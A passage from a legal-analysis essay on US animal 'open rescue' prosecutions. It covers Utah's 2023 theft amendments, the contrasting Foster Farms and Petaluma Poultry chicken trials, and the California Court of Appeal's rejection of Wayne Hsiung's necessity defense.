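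Another Republican, Casey Snyder, asked the committee whether neglecting his Mustang would give a stranger the right to put new tires on it and drive it away. Opponents replied that animals are not cars. They also worried that the first draft, which covered domestic animals, might criminalize breaking a window to free a dog from a hot car. The sponsors removed the reference to domestic animals, and the committee approved the bill 11–0. Walt Brooks, who chaired the committee, suggested, as a compromise, that farms sell such pigs to activists for a dollar.

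The Senate passed the bill 19–7, with one Republican joining all six Democrats against it, and Governor Spencer Cox signed it. As St. George News noted, the change was not retroactive, so the acquittals stood.

Under the Utah Legislature's *Theft Defense Amendments* (2023), it is not a defense to theft that a person took livestock because it was "sick, injured, or a liability to the owner." This plainly targets the Smithfield argument, but the wording does not quite match it. The 2022 jury instructions required prosecutors to prove that the piglets had value, so lack of value was a gap in the state's case rather than a defense in the strict sense. A defense lawyer could argue that the legislature abolished a defense but did not change what the state must prove. Prosecutors would answer that the legislature's purpose is obvious, and a trial judge would probably agree and decline to repeat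 the 2022 instruction.

The legislature left in place another defense in the same section of the code, for people who honestly believed that they had a right to take the property in the way they did, or that the owner would have consented if present. A rescuer who had received a favorable opinion from a lawyer beforehand could try to use the first of these grounds. The jury would then have to decide whether the rescuer sincerely believed that the law allowed the rescue, and the price of a piglet would matter much less.

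## Two California chicken trials with opposite verdicts

The next trial in which defense lawyers argued that a sick animal is worthless to its owner was in Merced County, California. In March 2023, the jury acquitted two DxE activists of stealing chickens from Foster Farms, one of the largest poultry companies in the United States. In October 2025, a jury in Sonoma County convicted another DxE activist, Zoe Rosenberg, on every count over chickens she had taken from a plant owned by Perdue Farms. In both cases, the birds were about to go to slaughter, and Chris Carraway gave a closing argument for the defense. Both judges barred the necessity defense but let jurors hear that the defendants had thought they were acting legally.

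### The Foster Farms trial

In September 2021, a truck carrying caged chickens stopped on the road outside the Foster Farms slaughterhouse in Livingston. Alexandra Paul, an actor known for "Baywatch," and Alicia Santurio ran up to it, opened a cage, took two chickens and ran back to their car. DxE posted video of this within an hour. The same day, it released hidden-camera footage from inside the slaughterhouse, which showed chickens missing both the stun bath and the device meant to cut their necks, on a line moving at 140 shackles a minute. The activists named the chickens Ethan and Jax. Ethan died four days later, and Jax recovered after intensive veterinary care.

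Prosecutors charged both women with misdemeanor theft, which carried up to six months in jail, according to Bovine Veterinarian's *Animal Activist and Former Baywatch Star Found Not Guilty in ‘Open Rescue’* (2023). The women turned down several plea offers because they wanted to draw attention to their tactics and the treatment of the birds, according to a summary of Vox's reporting published by NCJA, a criminal justice association. The trial began on March 7, 2023.

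According to Turlock Journal's *Foster Farms chicken rescuers found not guilty*, Judge Paul Lo refused to allow a necessity defense but accepted defenses of mistake of law and advice of counsel, a defendant's claim to have relied in good faith on what a lawyer said. This let the defendants, Paul and Santurio, tell the jury about their conversations with lawyers and their belief that they had a right to take the birds. But Lo did not let jurors see the lawyers' written opinions or the slaughterhouse footage, which Paul said she had watched, so they had to judge the women's sincerity mainly from the women's testimony. Santurio also described the cruelty and neglect she had seen while investigating five Foster Farms facilities.

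The evidence that the birds were sick was strong. The University of California, Davis had examined Ethan's body and found infectious bronchitis virus and two kinds of bacteria. The veterinarian who had testified for the defense in Utah told the Merced jurors that the virus was extremely contagious and could kill up to 60 percent of infected birds. The truck's driver testified that birds died in the truck every day.

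The defense used this evidence to argue that the two chickens were unfit for the food supply and therefore worth nothing to Foster Farms. This argument has two weaknesses. The company might have missed the illness and sold the birds for a few dollars, and the laboratory report covered only Ethan. Still, the jurors did not need to accept it if they thought the women honestly believed they had a legal right to take the birds.

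The jury deliberated for six hours and acquitted both women on March 17, according to Direct Action Everywhere's *Alicia and Alexandra acquitted in the Foster Farms Trial* (2023). Lo thanked the jurors and told them the case was "about very important principles" and not just two chickens. The district attorney maintained after the verdict that such rescues were illegal, and DxE replied that it would continue them.

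Five weeks later, three of the jurors appeared with the defendants and their lawyers at a law school event in San Francisco (*UC Law Summit Explores Impact and Implications of Historic Animal Rights Trial*, 2023). Their attendance suggests some sympathy for the women, but it may have developed after the verdict, and the other nine jurors may not have shared it.

### The Petaluma Poultry trial

Rosenberg acted less than three months after the Merced verdict. She was a student at the University of California, Berkeley, and had been a DxE organizer since she was 12. On June 13, 2023, she entered the Petaluma Poultry slaughterhouse disguised as a worker, with a fake badge and an earpiece. She took four chickens from a trailer, put them in buckets and left. She posted a video of the removal online, and at trial she did not deny taking the birds.

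This operation was much larger than the one in Livingston. According to *Zoe Rosenberg Sentenced to 90 Days Jail After Jury Trial Conviction* (2025), from the Sonoma County District Attorney's Office, Rosenberg and her associates had been entering the plant for two months, some of them at night through a cut fence. They planted hidden cameras, photographed and took business records, and attached trackers to all twelve of the company's transport trailers. On June 13, a second team stayed inside until it set off the alarms, then opened the front gate to a larger group. A third team stopped one of the company's trucks in another county and took more birds.

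Prosecutors charged Rosenberg with felony conspiracy, two misdemeanor counts of trespass and one of tampering with a vehicle. She faced up to four and a half years in custody. Raven Deerbrook, a former DxE member who had investigated the plant, faced similar charges but reached a plea agreement in June 2024 and later testified for Rosenberg.

The charges did not include theft. Rosenberg told the Associated Press, in a report in The Business Journal (2025), that prosecutors had dropped a theft charge because it would have meant telling jurors that the chickens were sick and worth only $24. Kristen Stilt, a Harvard law professor, told Harvard Law Today that Sonoma County prosecutors may have charged trespass to avoid the kind of evidence that had come out in Utah. Their explanations are plausible, but neither woman took part in the decision. Prosecutors may also have thought that a minor theft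 count would add little to a felony charge.

Judge Kenneth Gnoss barred the necessity defense. Stilt and another law professor, Matthew Liebman, wrote in *Why rescuing animals should never be a crime* that the court did not consider harm to animals the kind of "significant evil" that the defense covers. On that view, better evidence about these four birds would not have made the defense available to Rosenberg.

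Gnoss did allow some evidence about the birds and about Rosenberg's motives. The most detailed account of his rulings comes from DxE staff, who attended each day and openly sided with Rosenberg. *Perdue Rescue Trial Court Watch* (Tanner, 2025) reports that witnesses could not describe investigations from before 2023 or at other sites, but that Rosenberg could briefly explain how they had shaped her beliefs. In one example, Sonoma County officers had let activists take an injured bird from a farm that supplied the plant. Gnoss also barred the prosecution from questioning witnesses about their support for Measure J, a 2024 ballot proposal to ban large animal farms in the county.

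The two sides disputed whether the four birds were sick. Carla Cabral, a veterinary technician who had looked after them for a month, testified that they had diarrhea, wounds and trouble walking. Deputy District Attorney Matt Hobson got her to confirm that none had a fever, and he suggested that being carried in a bucket might have caused the diarrhea. He also showed jurors her social media posts about animal rights. She acknowledged that she was not completely unbiased, according to the Press Democrat's *Prosecutors challenge witness' impartiality in Zoe Rosenberg animal rights trial*.

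The prosecution and the defense disagree about what the jury saw. The district attorney's office said that the defense offered no medical records, no expert veterinary testimony and only two photographs, neither of which showed the injuries Rosenberg had described. Tanner wrote that jurors saw photographs and videos of the birds receiving care. Gnoss had ruled before the trial that the veterinary records were admissible, but the defense may not have introduced them. He also accepted Cabral as an expert in caring for animals, a different field from veterinary medicine.

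Jurors also heard conflicting explanations of Deerbrook's photographs of bright red carcasses. Rosenberg believed that the plant had boiled these birds alive. In this type of slaughterhouse, a bird that misses both the stunner and the blade can enter the scalding tank conscious. A Perdue manager testified that the red color could have come from a dye that plants spray on waste to mark it as unfit for people to eat. Carraway replied that a spray should also have colored the birds' feathers and feet, which were not red in the photographs. Rosenberg admitted that she had never seen a bird boiled alive, even though her group had hidden cameras in the plant. Her lawyers relied instead on company documents that they said recorded the number of such birds, and on video of chickens still moving as they left the stunner.

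Gnoss instructed the jurors to acquit Rosenberg of conspiracy and of trespass with intent to interfere with a business if she had made a good-faith mistake about the law. The instruction did not apply to the other two counts, which required only general intent. King (2025) recounted in *Perdue Rescue Trial Court Watch* that Hobson told jurors Rosenberg had openly admitted the conduct behind those two counts, and that he spent most of his closing argument on the conspiracy and business-interference charges.

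The prosecutor argued that Rosenberg wanted publicity. The removal took place during DxE's annual conference and on her twenty-first birthday, and she went on a speaking tour before the trial. He asked jurors whether they would have waited weeks if they had thought a plant was boiling dogs alive. Carraway answered that of course Rosenberg wanted people to know, because she could not rescue every bird herself. He said a lawyer who had been a federal prosecutor for longer than she had been alive had told her the plan was legal.

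The argument about publicity is weaker than it sounds, because the jury had to decide whether Rosenberg honestly thought she was acting legally, and people can seek publicity for something they believe is lawful. The recent Merced acquittal, though not a precedent, had given her some reason to think her actions were legal. Her disguise is better evidence for the prosecution, because people who are confident they are acting legally have less reason to wear a fake badge. But the plant would have stopped her at the door whether or not the law allowed a rescue, so she had a reason to disguise herself even if she thought it did.

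After a trial of about seven weeks, the jury deliberated for three and a half hours on October 29, 2025, and found her guilty on all four counts. On December 3, Gnoss sentenced her to 90 days in jail, 60 of which she could serve through alternatives such as house arrest, and two years of probation. The district attorney had asked for six months with no alternatives. Fortune's *Gen Z activist gets jail time for liberating chickens from Perdue plant* (2025) reported that Gnoss also ordered her to stay away from every Perdue facility in the county.

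The district attorney's office put restitution at about $102,000, subject to a later hearing, and Rosenberg said she would contest the amount. The claim is more than 4,000 times the $24 value of the four birds. Most of it appears to be for the disruption, since the company stalled production on June 13 and called employees in the following Saturday to make up for it.

The Press Democrat reported that Rosenberg served 14 days in jail because California gives credit for good behavior. She then began house arrest on January 14, 2026, and UnchainedTV's *Zoe Rosenberg Freed from House Arrest, Returns Immediately to Rescuing Chickens* (2026) reported on February 12 that she had completed it.

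### Disease and the lawful routes for complaints

Farmers object to open rescue partly because visitors can carry viruses between flocks on their boots and clothing. Poultry companies restrict who enters for this reason. The Sonoma district attorney's office said that the June 13 entry had created "significant biosecurity and sanitation risks" in a plant that supplies food across the country. Mike Weber co-owns a Petaluma chicken farm that DxE entered in 2018. He complained in KQED's *Why This Berkeley Animal Rights Activist Could Go to Prison* that hundreds of people had pried open the doors, run through the chicken houses, and held birds so badly that the birds gasped for air.

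This matters for the necessity defense, which fails if the defendant created a greater danger than the one avoided. Suppose walking into a barn of 100,000 hens carries a one in 10,000 chance of starting an outbreak that kills them all. The expected loss is ten hens, so a rescuer who carries out four has done more harm than good on average. The true probability could be far lower, especially if the visitor wears clean protective clothing, and employees and delivery drivers also come and go. But rescuers usually remove very few birds, so even a small risk to the rest of the flock can outweigh the benefit.

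DxE's supporters reply that the farms are already full of disease. Ethan's infections are evidence of this, and the defense in Merced argued that sending such birds into the food supply was a risk to public health. But removing a bird with a highly contagious virus is also dangerous, because the bird can infect others at the clinic or sanctuary. Rescuers can reduce this risk by quarantining it.

The objection about disease is much stronger at a farm than it was in either of these cases. Paul and Santurio stood on a road and opened one cage on a truck bound for slaughter, so any infection they brought would mostly have threatened birds that were about to die. The chickens at Petaluma Poultry were also about to die, but people had entered the plant repeatedly and could have contaminated food. The trailers also carried live birds from farms. The district attorney's office identified no resulting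 infection or contaminated product, though it could fairly argue that the activists had no right to take that risk.

Prosecutors and companies also argue that activists should report cruelty to the authorities instead of breaking in. The U.S. Department of Agriculture regulates the Petaluma plant, and the sheriff, the police and the district attorney can investigate cruelty. Activists can also campaign for new laws, as DxE did with Measure J, which voters overwhelmingly rejected. According to *Perdue Rescue Trial Court Watch* (Zirbel, 2025), Rosenberg's lawyer Kevin Little told the jury that before June 13 she had alerted the sheriff's office, the district attorney and animal welfare agencies, and that they had repeatedly told her they were not interested.

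The authorities may have declined to act because they investigated the complaints and found no crime, or because they never investigated. The district attorney's office called the claims unsubstantiated. If a real investigation led it to that view, the lawful route had worked and the activists simply disagreed with the result. David Arvizo, the deputy who was the state's first witness, testified that he knew of no investigation of the plant by the Petaluma police or the sheriff. He also knew of no complaints before June 13, and he did not inspect any birds when he arrived that day. His testimony gives some support to the claim that the complaints were never investigated, but does not prove it. Davis Vanguard's *Animal Rescuer Zoe Rosenberg Sentenced to 90 Days for Saving Chickens* (2025) reported that local authorities again declined to charge the company about two weeks before Rosenberg's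 sentencing.

### What could explain the verdicts

| | Merced County, 2023 | Sonoma County, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Birds taken | Two, from a truck on a road | Four, from a trailer at a slaughterhouse |
| Charges | Misdemeanor theft | Felony conspiracy; misdemeanor trespass (two counts) and vehicle tampering |
| Plea deals | Defendants refused several offers | Co-defendant accepted one |
| Necessity defense | Barred | Barred |
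| Mistake of law | Allowed | Allowed on two of four counts |
| Evidence of illness | University laboratory report and a veterinarian's testimony | Testimony from a caretaker with ties to DxE |
| Deliberation | 6 hours | 3.5 hours |
| Verdict | Not guilty | Guilty on all counts |
| Sentence | None | 90 days (60 by alternatives), two years' probation, about $102,000 restitution claimed |

The difference in charges probably explains part of the difference in verdicts. Rosenberg could hardly have won on the two general intent counts, because she admitted the conduct and the jury could not acquit her for believing it was legal. The Merced jurors had no such charge to decide. Prosecutors there could perhaps have brought one, since Paul and Santurio had also opened a cage on someone else's truck. The split verdict in Adam Durand's New York case is better evidence than a comparison of two juries,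 because a single jury decided both kinds of charge.

But this does not explain why the Sonoma jury also convicted Rosenberg of conspiracy and of trespass with intent to interfere with a business. Jurors could have acquitted her on those counts for the same reason available to the Merced jurors, an honest belief that the law allowed her actions. Either they did not think she had this belief or they thought it did not cover everything she had done. A lawyer's opinion that people may rescue suffering animals would not obviously extend to copying company records or tracking trucks.

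The extent of the planning may therefore have mattered more than the label on the charge. Both groups planned ahead, and DxE had coordinated the Livingston removal with the release of its footage. But the jurors in Merced could picture two women helping two sick birds, whereas the jurors in Santa Rosa spent weeks hearing about disguises, trackers and security footage from April, May and June. Hobson used this history in the question about the dogs to argue that there had been no emergency. The investigation probably hurt Rosenberg's defense on balance, although it gave her a stronger basis for her beliefs than a single glance into a truck would have.

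The evidence about the animals was also weaker in Sonoma County. Both judges excluded much of what the activists knew about the companies, but the Merced jurors had a university's finding that one of the birds had been seriously ill, and that bird had died within days. All four birds in the Sonoma County case had survived, and the main witness to their illness was a supporter of the cause whom Hobson could attack as biased. Jurors who doubted that the birds were sick would have more easily believed that Rosenberg had taken them for a campaign.

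The local farm economy is a less convincing explanation. The Business Journal said that Rosenberg faced an uphill battle in a county where agriculture is one of the main industries. But Merced County, where Foster Farms runs the slaughterhouse, depends even more heavily on farming, and its jurors acquitted Paul and Santurio. Sonoma's history with DxE could matter more than its economy. The group had targeted local farms for years, a jury there had convicted Hsiung in 2023, and the fight over Measure J had taken place a year before Rosenberg's trial. Many residents would have formed an opinion of DxE before they received a jury summons, although both sides used a questionnaire to screen for bias.

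Two trials are not enough to determine which of these differences decided the verdicts, because the cases differed in almost every respect, including the defendants, the length of the trial, the losses claimed and the jurors. Other cases do not show a clear pattern either. The Utah jury also acquitted, but the North Carolina jury in Hsiung's goat case convicted. A better test would be a Sonoma jury trial in which the only charge was theft of a sick bird from a truck, but prosecutors have little reason to bring such a case after the Merced acquittal.

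### Rosenberg's appeal

Rosenberg's lawyers filed a notice of appeal immediately after the sentencing, and no decision had appeared by early December 2026. Meanwhile, the California Court of Appeal overturned two of Hsiung's convictions because the trial judge had wrongly limited his evidence for mistake of law (Local News Matters, 2026). The two counts were conspiracy and trespass with intent to interfere with a business, the same offenses on which Rosenberg's jury could consider her beliefs.

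Her case is harder than Hsiung's on this point because Gnoss instructed the jury on mistake of law and she was able to testify about her reasons. She could argue that Gnoss excluded too much of the evidence that had shaped her beliefs, and that he was wrong to refuse to tell jurors explicitly that good faith depends on what she actually believed, not on what a reasonable person would have believed. Neither argument would help her with the remaining trespass count or the vehicle count. To justify that conduct, she would need the necessity defense, which the appeal court rejected in Hsiung's case.

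## The California appeal: why necessity failed

On April 30, 2026, the California Court of Appeal ruled that Hsiung had no right to present a necessity defense to the jury that convicted him over his actions at two Sonoma County poultry farms. The trial judge had held that necessity never covers preventing harm to an animal. The three appeal judges left that question open. They rejected the defense because, in their view, Hsiung and his colleagues had planned for so long that they could not have been responding to an emergency. But they overturned two of his three convictions because the trial judge had wrongly kept the jury from hearing that lawyers had advised him necessity would justify a rescue.

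### The two farms and the 2023 trial

Hsiung had been investigating Sunrise Farms for almost two years when he arrived with several hundred activists on May 29, 2018. As the group walked past Mike Weber, one of the owners, an activist opened the door of a large barn and farm workers struggled to push it shut. A co-owner repeatedly told the activists to leave. Instead, they went to a second barn and carried out several chickens. Officers then arrested Hsiung and many others.

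Hsiung played a smaller part in the second action, at Reichardt Duck Farm, which had concerned other DxE activists since about 2014. Hsiung obtained their footage and showed it to the veterinarian who had reviewed the Sunrise film and to Bonnie Klapper, a former federal prosecutor. Klapper advised that activists could lawfully enter the farm to help or rescue the ducks. On June 3, 2019, activists took several ducks to a veterinarian. Others locked themselves by the neck to the processing line with bicycle locks, and the line unexpectedly began to move. Workers stopped it before anyone was seriously hurt, but the incident damaged the line.

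Hsiung had given the Reichardt activists legal advice while they were planning, but he disapproved of lockdowns and did not join the action. He came later that day to lead a vigil outside, where officers arrested him. Harvard Law Today reports that Hsiung carried off 70 dying ducks himself, which does not match the court's account.

The trial began on September 8, 2023, and Hsiung represented himself. Prosecutors had charged him with two kinds of trespass, refusing to leave private property and entering with intent to interfere with a business, and with a felony conspiracy to commit each. On November 2, after more than a week of deliberation, the jury convicted him of both trespasses and of conspiring to commit the first kind. The jurors could not agree on the other conspiracy charge, and prosecutors chose not to retry it. Hsiung served about half of a 90-day sentence, according to Roemer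 (2026), in *Can you trespass to save a chicken?*

### The trial judge's ruling

Hsiung had asked the judge, Laura Passaglia, to instruct the jury on necessity, and his offer of proof addressed all six requirements. He believed that he had to trespass to stop "ongoing and unlawful harm to animals," which he had not caused. He had asked the authorities for help dozens of times, including on the morning of the Sunrise action. The activists who entered barns wore biosecurity gear approved by a veterinarian and had trained in nonviolence. Experts had told him that the animals were suffering and that a rescue would be lawful, and several investigations supported what they said.

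Passaglia refused. She understood necessity as a defense for rare cases in which a person faces death or serious injury and no lawful step would work in time. She said that, under the authorities before her, the defense "does not include non-human at this time." She was concerned that if she extended it to one kind of animal, she would have no principled way to exclude any other living thing.

The defense had also argued that salmonella in the farm's eggs endangered people. Passaglia accepted that this was the right kind of harm but thought the activists' actions did not match it. They had removed suffering birds and publicized the farm's practices. She suggested that if they had believed contaminated eggs were about to reach shoppers, they might have tried to delay the trucks until a regulator could act.

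Finally, she saw a conflict between claiming an immediate danger and organizing an event to combat it. This point was secondary in her ruling but became the main one on appeal.

### Why the appeal judges found no emergency

A defendant must offer evidence on all six requirements to get a jury instruction on necessity. This allowed the appeal judges to assume that harm to an animal could count and still rule against Hsiung.

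Hsiung argued that necessity depends on public policy and that California's policy opposes animal cruelty, since the legislature has made it a crime. The judges began by agreeing with both points. They relied on *People v. Youngblood* (2001), in which a woman convicted of hoarding 92 stray cats said she was saving them from euthanasia by animal control. That court looked to public policy and denied her the defense because state law expressly allows shelters to euthanize stray cats. Hsiung's position was stronger because the law forbids the neglect he said he was preventing.

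But the judges added that a policy against cruelty does not entitle people to enforce it themselves on someone else's land, particularly on a commercial farm that a separate code regulates. They cited a section that forbids removing livestock from slaughterhouse pens without a state permit, to prevent the spread of disease. That section fits Sunrise poorly, because it covers animals awaiting immediate slaughter and the activists took hens from an egg farm. The broader point is also weaker than it looks, because every successful necessity defense excuses someone for acting on their own when the law would otherwise forbid it.

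The judges did not rely on this reasoning. In a footnote, they observed that neither they nor the California Supreme Court had limited the necessity defense to cases of physical harm to humans. The court in *Youngblood* had considered the defense in a case about animals without ruling it out in principle, and courts in other states had accepted damage to property as sufficient harm. The judges said the debate raised "interesting issues" that they did not need to decide.

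The judges rejected Hsiung's claim because California decisions consistently require an imminent danger. The activists had obtained legal advice, hired a veterinarian to review footage, and trained groups for vigils, a lockdown and removals in biohazard suits. They had timed both actions to fall during or just before DxE's annual conference. Hsiung had said "these were not hasty decisions." The judges quoted a dictionary that defines an emergency as an unforeseen combination of circumstances that calls for immediate action, and concluded that he had not been responding to anything unforeseen.

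They contrasted his case with *People v. Lovercamp* (1974), in which a prisoner said she had escaped because a group of inmates was about to attack her sexually. The court in *Lovercamp* allowed a limited necessity defense for prisoners who escape, on five conditions:

1. The prisoner faced a specific threat of death, sexual attack or substantial injury in the immediate future.
2. There was no time to complain to the authorities, or a history of futile complaints showed that complaining would achieve nothing.
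3. There was no time or opportunity to go to court.
4. The prisoner used no force against staff or other innocent people.
5. The prisoner reported to the authorities immediately after reaching safety.

Hsiung's record of unanswered complaints fits the second condition well. But he would have had difficulty with the first, because he decided to go to Sunrise before he knew which birds he would find there. He would also have had difficulty with the third, since he had almost two years in which to go to court.

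*Lovercamp* helps Hsiung more on the question of who can benefit from necessity. Earlier California decisions had refused the defense to escaped prisoners even when their lives were in danger. Berry (2025), in *Application for Leave to File Amicus Curiae Brief*, cites the case as an example of judges extending an old defense because fairness required it. The appeal judges emphasized that *Lovercamp* had placed "rigid limitations" on the defense. Both readings are fair, because the case supports extending necessity to a new group but also requires a specific and immediate threat.

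### The sworn complaint and other lawful routes

The judges had a second concern, which was that Hsiung had not tried everything the law offered. Section 599a of the Penal Code allows a person to swear before a magistrate that they believe someone is being cruel to animals at a particular place, or is about to be. The magistrate must then immediately issue a warrant for an officer to search the place and arrest anyone violating the cruelty laws. Hsiung had complained to the sheriff and the district attorney, but there was no evidence that he had ever sworn such a complaint. (The summary for farm owners by Simpson, in *California Court of Appeal Rejects “Necessity Defense” in Animal Rights Trespass Case*, misprints the section as 559a.)

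Hsiung's failure to seek a search warrant damages his necessity defense. He was a trained lawyer with expert opinions and plenty of footage, and swearing a complaint would have taken far less effort than organizing several hundred people. If a magistrate had refused him, or an officer had searched the barns and ignored dying birds, he would have had much better evidence that the lawful route did not work. His best reply is that the warrant would probably have gone to the same sheriff's office that had already failed to act. But an officer who ignores a letter may still obey a magistrate's order to search a building, and Hsiung could not know the result without trying.

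Other lawful routes were less promising. In 2017, in a case about elephants at the Los Angeles Zoo, the California Supreme Court held that people cannot use a civil lawsuit to enforce the criminal law against animal cruelty. A society for the prevention of cruelty to animals can bring a civil enforcement case, but no published appellate decision confirmed this until August 2025, according to the Animal Legal Defense Fund's *Appellate Court Ruling Confirms SPCA Authority to Enforce California Animal Protection Laws*. That case, which concerned a puppy mill, had begun in 2017, and an eight-year process is too slow to save a dying hen, even if it may reform a business.

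The judges based their conclusion on the lack of an emergency and said only that they "question" whether Hsiung had exhausted his lawful options. A future defendant who swears a complaint under section 599a would therefore remove the objection about lawful options but would still have to show an emergency.

They ended their discussion of necessity with a passage from *In re Weller* (1985), in which people who had trespassed at a nuclear missile plant failed to show that they lacked an adequate alternative. Justice Clinton White wrote that some unlawful protests may later be seen as justified or even "necessary," but that this can only be judged in hindsight. Until then, he wrote, protesters must be prepared to accept the consequences and hope that historians will judge them kindly.

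*Weller* is only a partial parallel, because trespassing at a missile plant does not stop any missile from being used. White's passage fits the vigil and live stream at Sunrise better than the removal of the birds. The judges did not separate them, perhaps because Hsiung had organized them as one event.

They also disagreed with the Washington Supreme Court's decision in the case of George Taylor, the clergyman who protested on the railroad tracks, to the extent that it conflicted with California law. A record of failed petitions like Taylor's does not help a California defendant who cannot also show an emergency.

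### The arguments for counting animals

Seven individuals and groups supported Hsiung with amicus briefs, which are written arguments from non-parties. The best-known brief focused on whether necessity can cover harm to an animal, a question the judges left undecided. A future defendant who can show an emergency will need that question answered.

The standard jury instruction refers to preventing "bodily harm or evil" to the defendant or "someone else." Before the trial, Stilt (2023) argued to Passaglia in *Notice of Motion and Motion for Leave to File Amicus Curiae Brief* that an animal can be someone else because it has a body that can be hurt. She notes that lawmakers have used a similar word, "others," to include animals. A California law protects volunteers from lawsuits to encourage them to "assist others in need during an emergency," and since 2019 it has also covered people who care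 for a pet or other domesticated animal.

This shows only that the wording can include animals. The wording may not matter much, though. As Berry points out, the prosecution acknowledged that jury instructions do not make law. They summarize what courts have decided, and no California court had decided this question.

Stilt's better argument comes from the law on animals in hot cars. Before 2016, California allowed only officials to break into a vehicle to save an animal. That year the legislature extended the permission to everyone because the police often could not arrive in time. To avoid liability, rescuers must:

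1. check that the car is locked or that there is no other reasonable way to get the animal out;
2. reasonably believe that the animal is in imminent danger;
3. contact the police, the fire department, animal control or 911 before breaking in;
4. use no more force than necessary;
5. stay with the animal in a safe place near the car;
6. hand it over to the first official who responds.

The law is not limited to pets. A state senate committee suggested restricting it to household animals, partly to avoid confusion about livestock trucks, but the legislature did not. Farmers can still transport animals in vehicles designed for the purpose. Stilt argues that if a farmer leaves a pig in a dangerously hot vehicle on the way to an auction, a passer-by who follows the six steps has the same protection as someone who saves a dog.

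Prosecutors can draw the opposite conclusion from the same law, since a legislature that wrote such a detailed exception for cars may not have wanted a vaguer one for barns. Passaglia similarly thought that a law with such specific conditions had little bearing on an open-ended defense like necessity.

Stilt answers this with a parallel law from 2021, which protects people who break into a car to save a child aged six or younger. She writes that it would be absurd to infer that someone who saved a choking toddler from a car in 2020 could not have pleaded necessity. This is a good reply because legislatures often write a specific rule to reassure people about something that a general rule might already allow, and a would-be rescuer needs clearer guidance than the necessity defense provides.

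Stilt also relies on section 597e of the Penal Code. Under that section, if an impounded domestic animal has gone without necessary food and water for more than 12 consecutive hours, anyone may enter the place where it is confined to feed it and may recover the cost from the owner. Passaglia let the jury consider whether Hsiung had believed that this section allowed his actions.

Both laws show that California sometimes puts an animal's welfare above an owner's right to exclude people, which is enough to support Stilt's claim that harm to an animal can count. But neither law lets anyone take an animal away permanently. Under section 597e, the animal stays where it is, and under the hot-car law, the rescuer gives it to an official. Open rescuers usually take animals to a veterinarian and then a sanctuary without letting the authorities decide what should happen to them. A prosecutor could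 argue that the legislature considered emergency help for animals and chose to allow a more limited form than open rescue.

Matthew Liebman wrote another brief, supported by more than twenty other law professors and scholars, including the constitutional lawyer Laurence Tribe and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum. Roemer reports that they argued that California law recognizes animals as sentient and that "animal suffering is a significant evil, both morally and legally." The second point is easy to support, because cruelty to animals can be a felony in California.

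Berry wrote his brief for the Nonhuman Rights Project, which campaigns for legal rights for animals. He argues that judges created the necessity defense and are responsible for keeping it in line with modern values. The prosecution replied that only the legislature should extend it. In *NhRP to California court*, Berry treats the question of who should extend the defense as critical in its own right. California's history supports him, since its courts developed the defense without a statute. His brief also cites a 2010 decision that allows police to enter a home without a warrant to help an animal in distress. If an animal's suffering can outweigh the constitutional protection of a private home, it is difficult to see why that suffering could never outweigh the law of trespass.

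Prosecutors had one decision directly in their favor. In *Brooks v. State* (2013), a Florida court refused a necessity defense to a man who had driven drunk to take a dying cat to an all-night clinic. The state's test refers to danger to the defendant "or others," and the court held that "others" could not include a cat. But the court gave almost no reasons, so the decision is a weak guide for California. The defendant would probably have lost anyway, because a drunk driver endangers everyone else on the road.

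The hardest question for prosecutors is why necessity should cover harm to property but not harm to animals. Courts have accepted the defense from people who killed deer or elk to protect their property, and an Alaska court held in 2022 that the loss of a salmon catch could be a significant enough harm. Suppose a flood threatens a barn full of hens, and the only way to save them is to cut through a neighbor's fence. If property counts and animals do not, the farmer could plead necessity because the hens are worth several thousand dollars, but a stranger who cut the fence to keep them from drowning could not rely on their suffering. A court could avoid this result only by excluding property as well or by letting animals count.

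Hsiung's supporters disagreed about whether the necessity defense covers preventing damage to property, though either side's argument would extend the defense to animals. Stilt writes that nobody could plead necessity for preventing damage to a car or a phone, because only a living body can suffer bodily harm. Berry relies on cases in which courts held that property does count. His position has more support from the courts, and the appeal judges cited the Alaska case in their footnote.

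### Harm that happens every day

Berry's brief did not address whether cruelty that continues for months can be an emergency. After the ruling, he argued in an email to Roemer that lasting cruelty is still an emergency if all lawful remedies have failed and the authorities will not step in. Activists also complained that judges had added the requirement of imminence to the traditional defense. The judges did acknowledge that some formulations of necessity require imminence outright, while others treat it as one factor in deciding whether the defendant's belief in the danger was reasonable.

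The disagreement is partly about whether the relevant harm is to the flock or to a particular bird. A farm's overcrowding may last for years and injure hens slowly, but a hen trapped away from water has only a short time to live. If one in twenty of Sunrise's 800,000 hens died in the barns each year, that would be 40,000 deaths a year, or about 110 a day. A rescuer could then be almost certain, weeks in advance, of finding birds that would otherwise be dead by evening. Stilt similarly told Harvard Law Today that the activists strongly believed they would find such an animal on any given day.

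On this view, the harm to each bird is imminent even though the harm in general is predictable. Similarly, a drowning is an emergency even if the lifeguard expected some swimmers to get into trouble. But a lifeguard is allowed to be on the beach, while Hsiung had to trespass before he could find out which birds needed help, so he committed the crime based on a prediction. He could not rely on the birds in his earlier footage, since those close to death when he filmed them had probably died before May 29.

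*In re Eichorn* (1998), which the appeal judges cited, shows that a lasting problem can qualify as an emergency. A homeless man had broken a city ban on sleeping in parks. The court held that a jury should have considered his necessity defense because there was evidence that he had nowhere else to sleep and that lack of sleep was a significant evil. His problem was not unforeseen in the dictionary sense, because a homeless man can predict in the morning that he will need to sleep that night, so the decision is hard to reconcile with a rule that emergencies must be unforeseen.

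A better explanation is that Eichorn could not wait. His need was recurring, but on the night in question he had to sleep somewhere. This reasoning helps a rescuer facing a dying hen, but not one planning an action for next month. It also suggests that the judges put too much weight on the word "unforeseen." The more important question is whether the defendant could have postponed the act without serious harm and used the time to do something lawful.

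But the judges had good reason to be cautious. If about 110 hens die in a farm's barns every day, then by this reasoning every day there is an emergency, and the requirement would exclude nobody. The judges quoted an earlier California decision that necessity is for an "extraordinary, or at least unusual, situation." Berry's definition could also cover almost any lasting dispute in which officials refuse to act, such as one over a polluting factory or a neglected prison. Berry would presumably answer that the other requirements still limit the defense, because the rescuer must still prevent more harm than they cause and exhaust the lawful alternatives. But those requirements would have to exclude many more cases, and juries would apply them with little guidance on how bad or how common a condition had to be.

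A court could take a middle position by requiring evidence of imminent harm to a particular animal while accepting that conditions at the farm made such harm predictable. People who entered to document or protest overcrowding could not use the defense, but a jury could consider it for a rescuer who acted on a recent sighting. A German court accepted necessity in a similar trespass case in 2018, so courts can apply the defense to farm animals. In California, though, the judges' wording makes even this position difficult to adopt.

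### What months of planning prove

Preparation like Hsiung's helps a defendant meet several of the six requirements. Someone who ran into a barn on impulse could more easily argue that there was an emergency, but would find it harder to show that they had reasonable grounds and took care not to spread disease.

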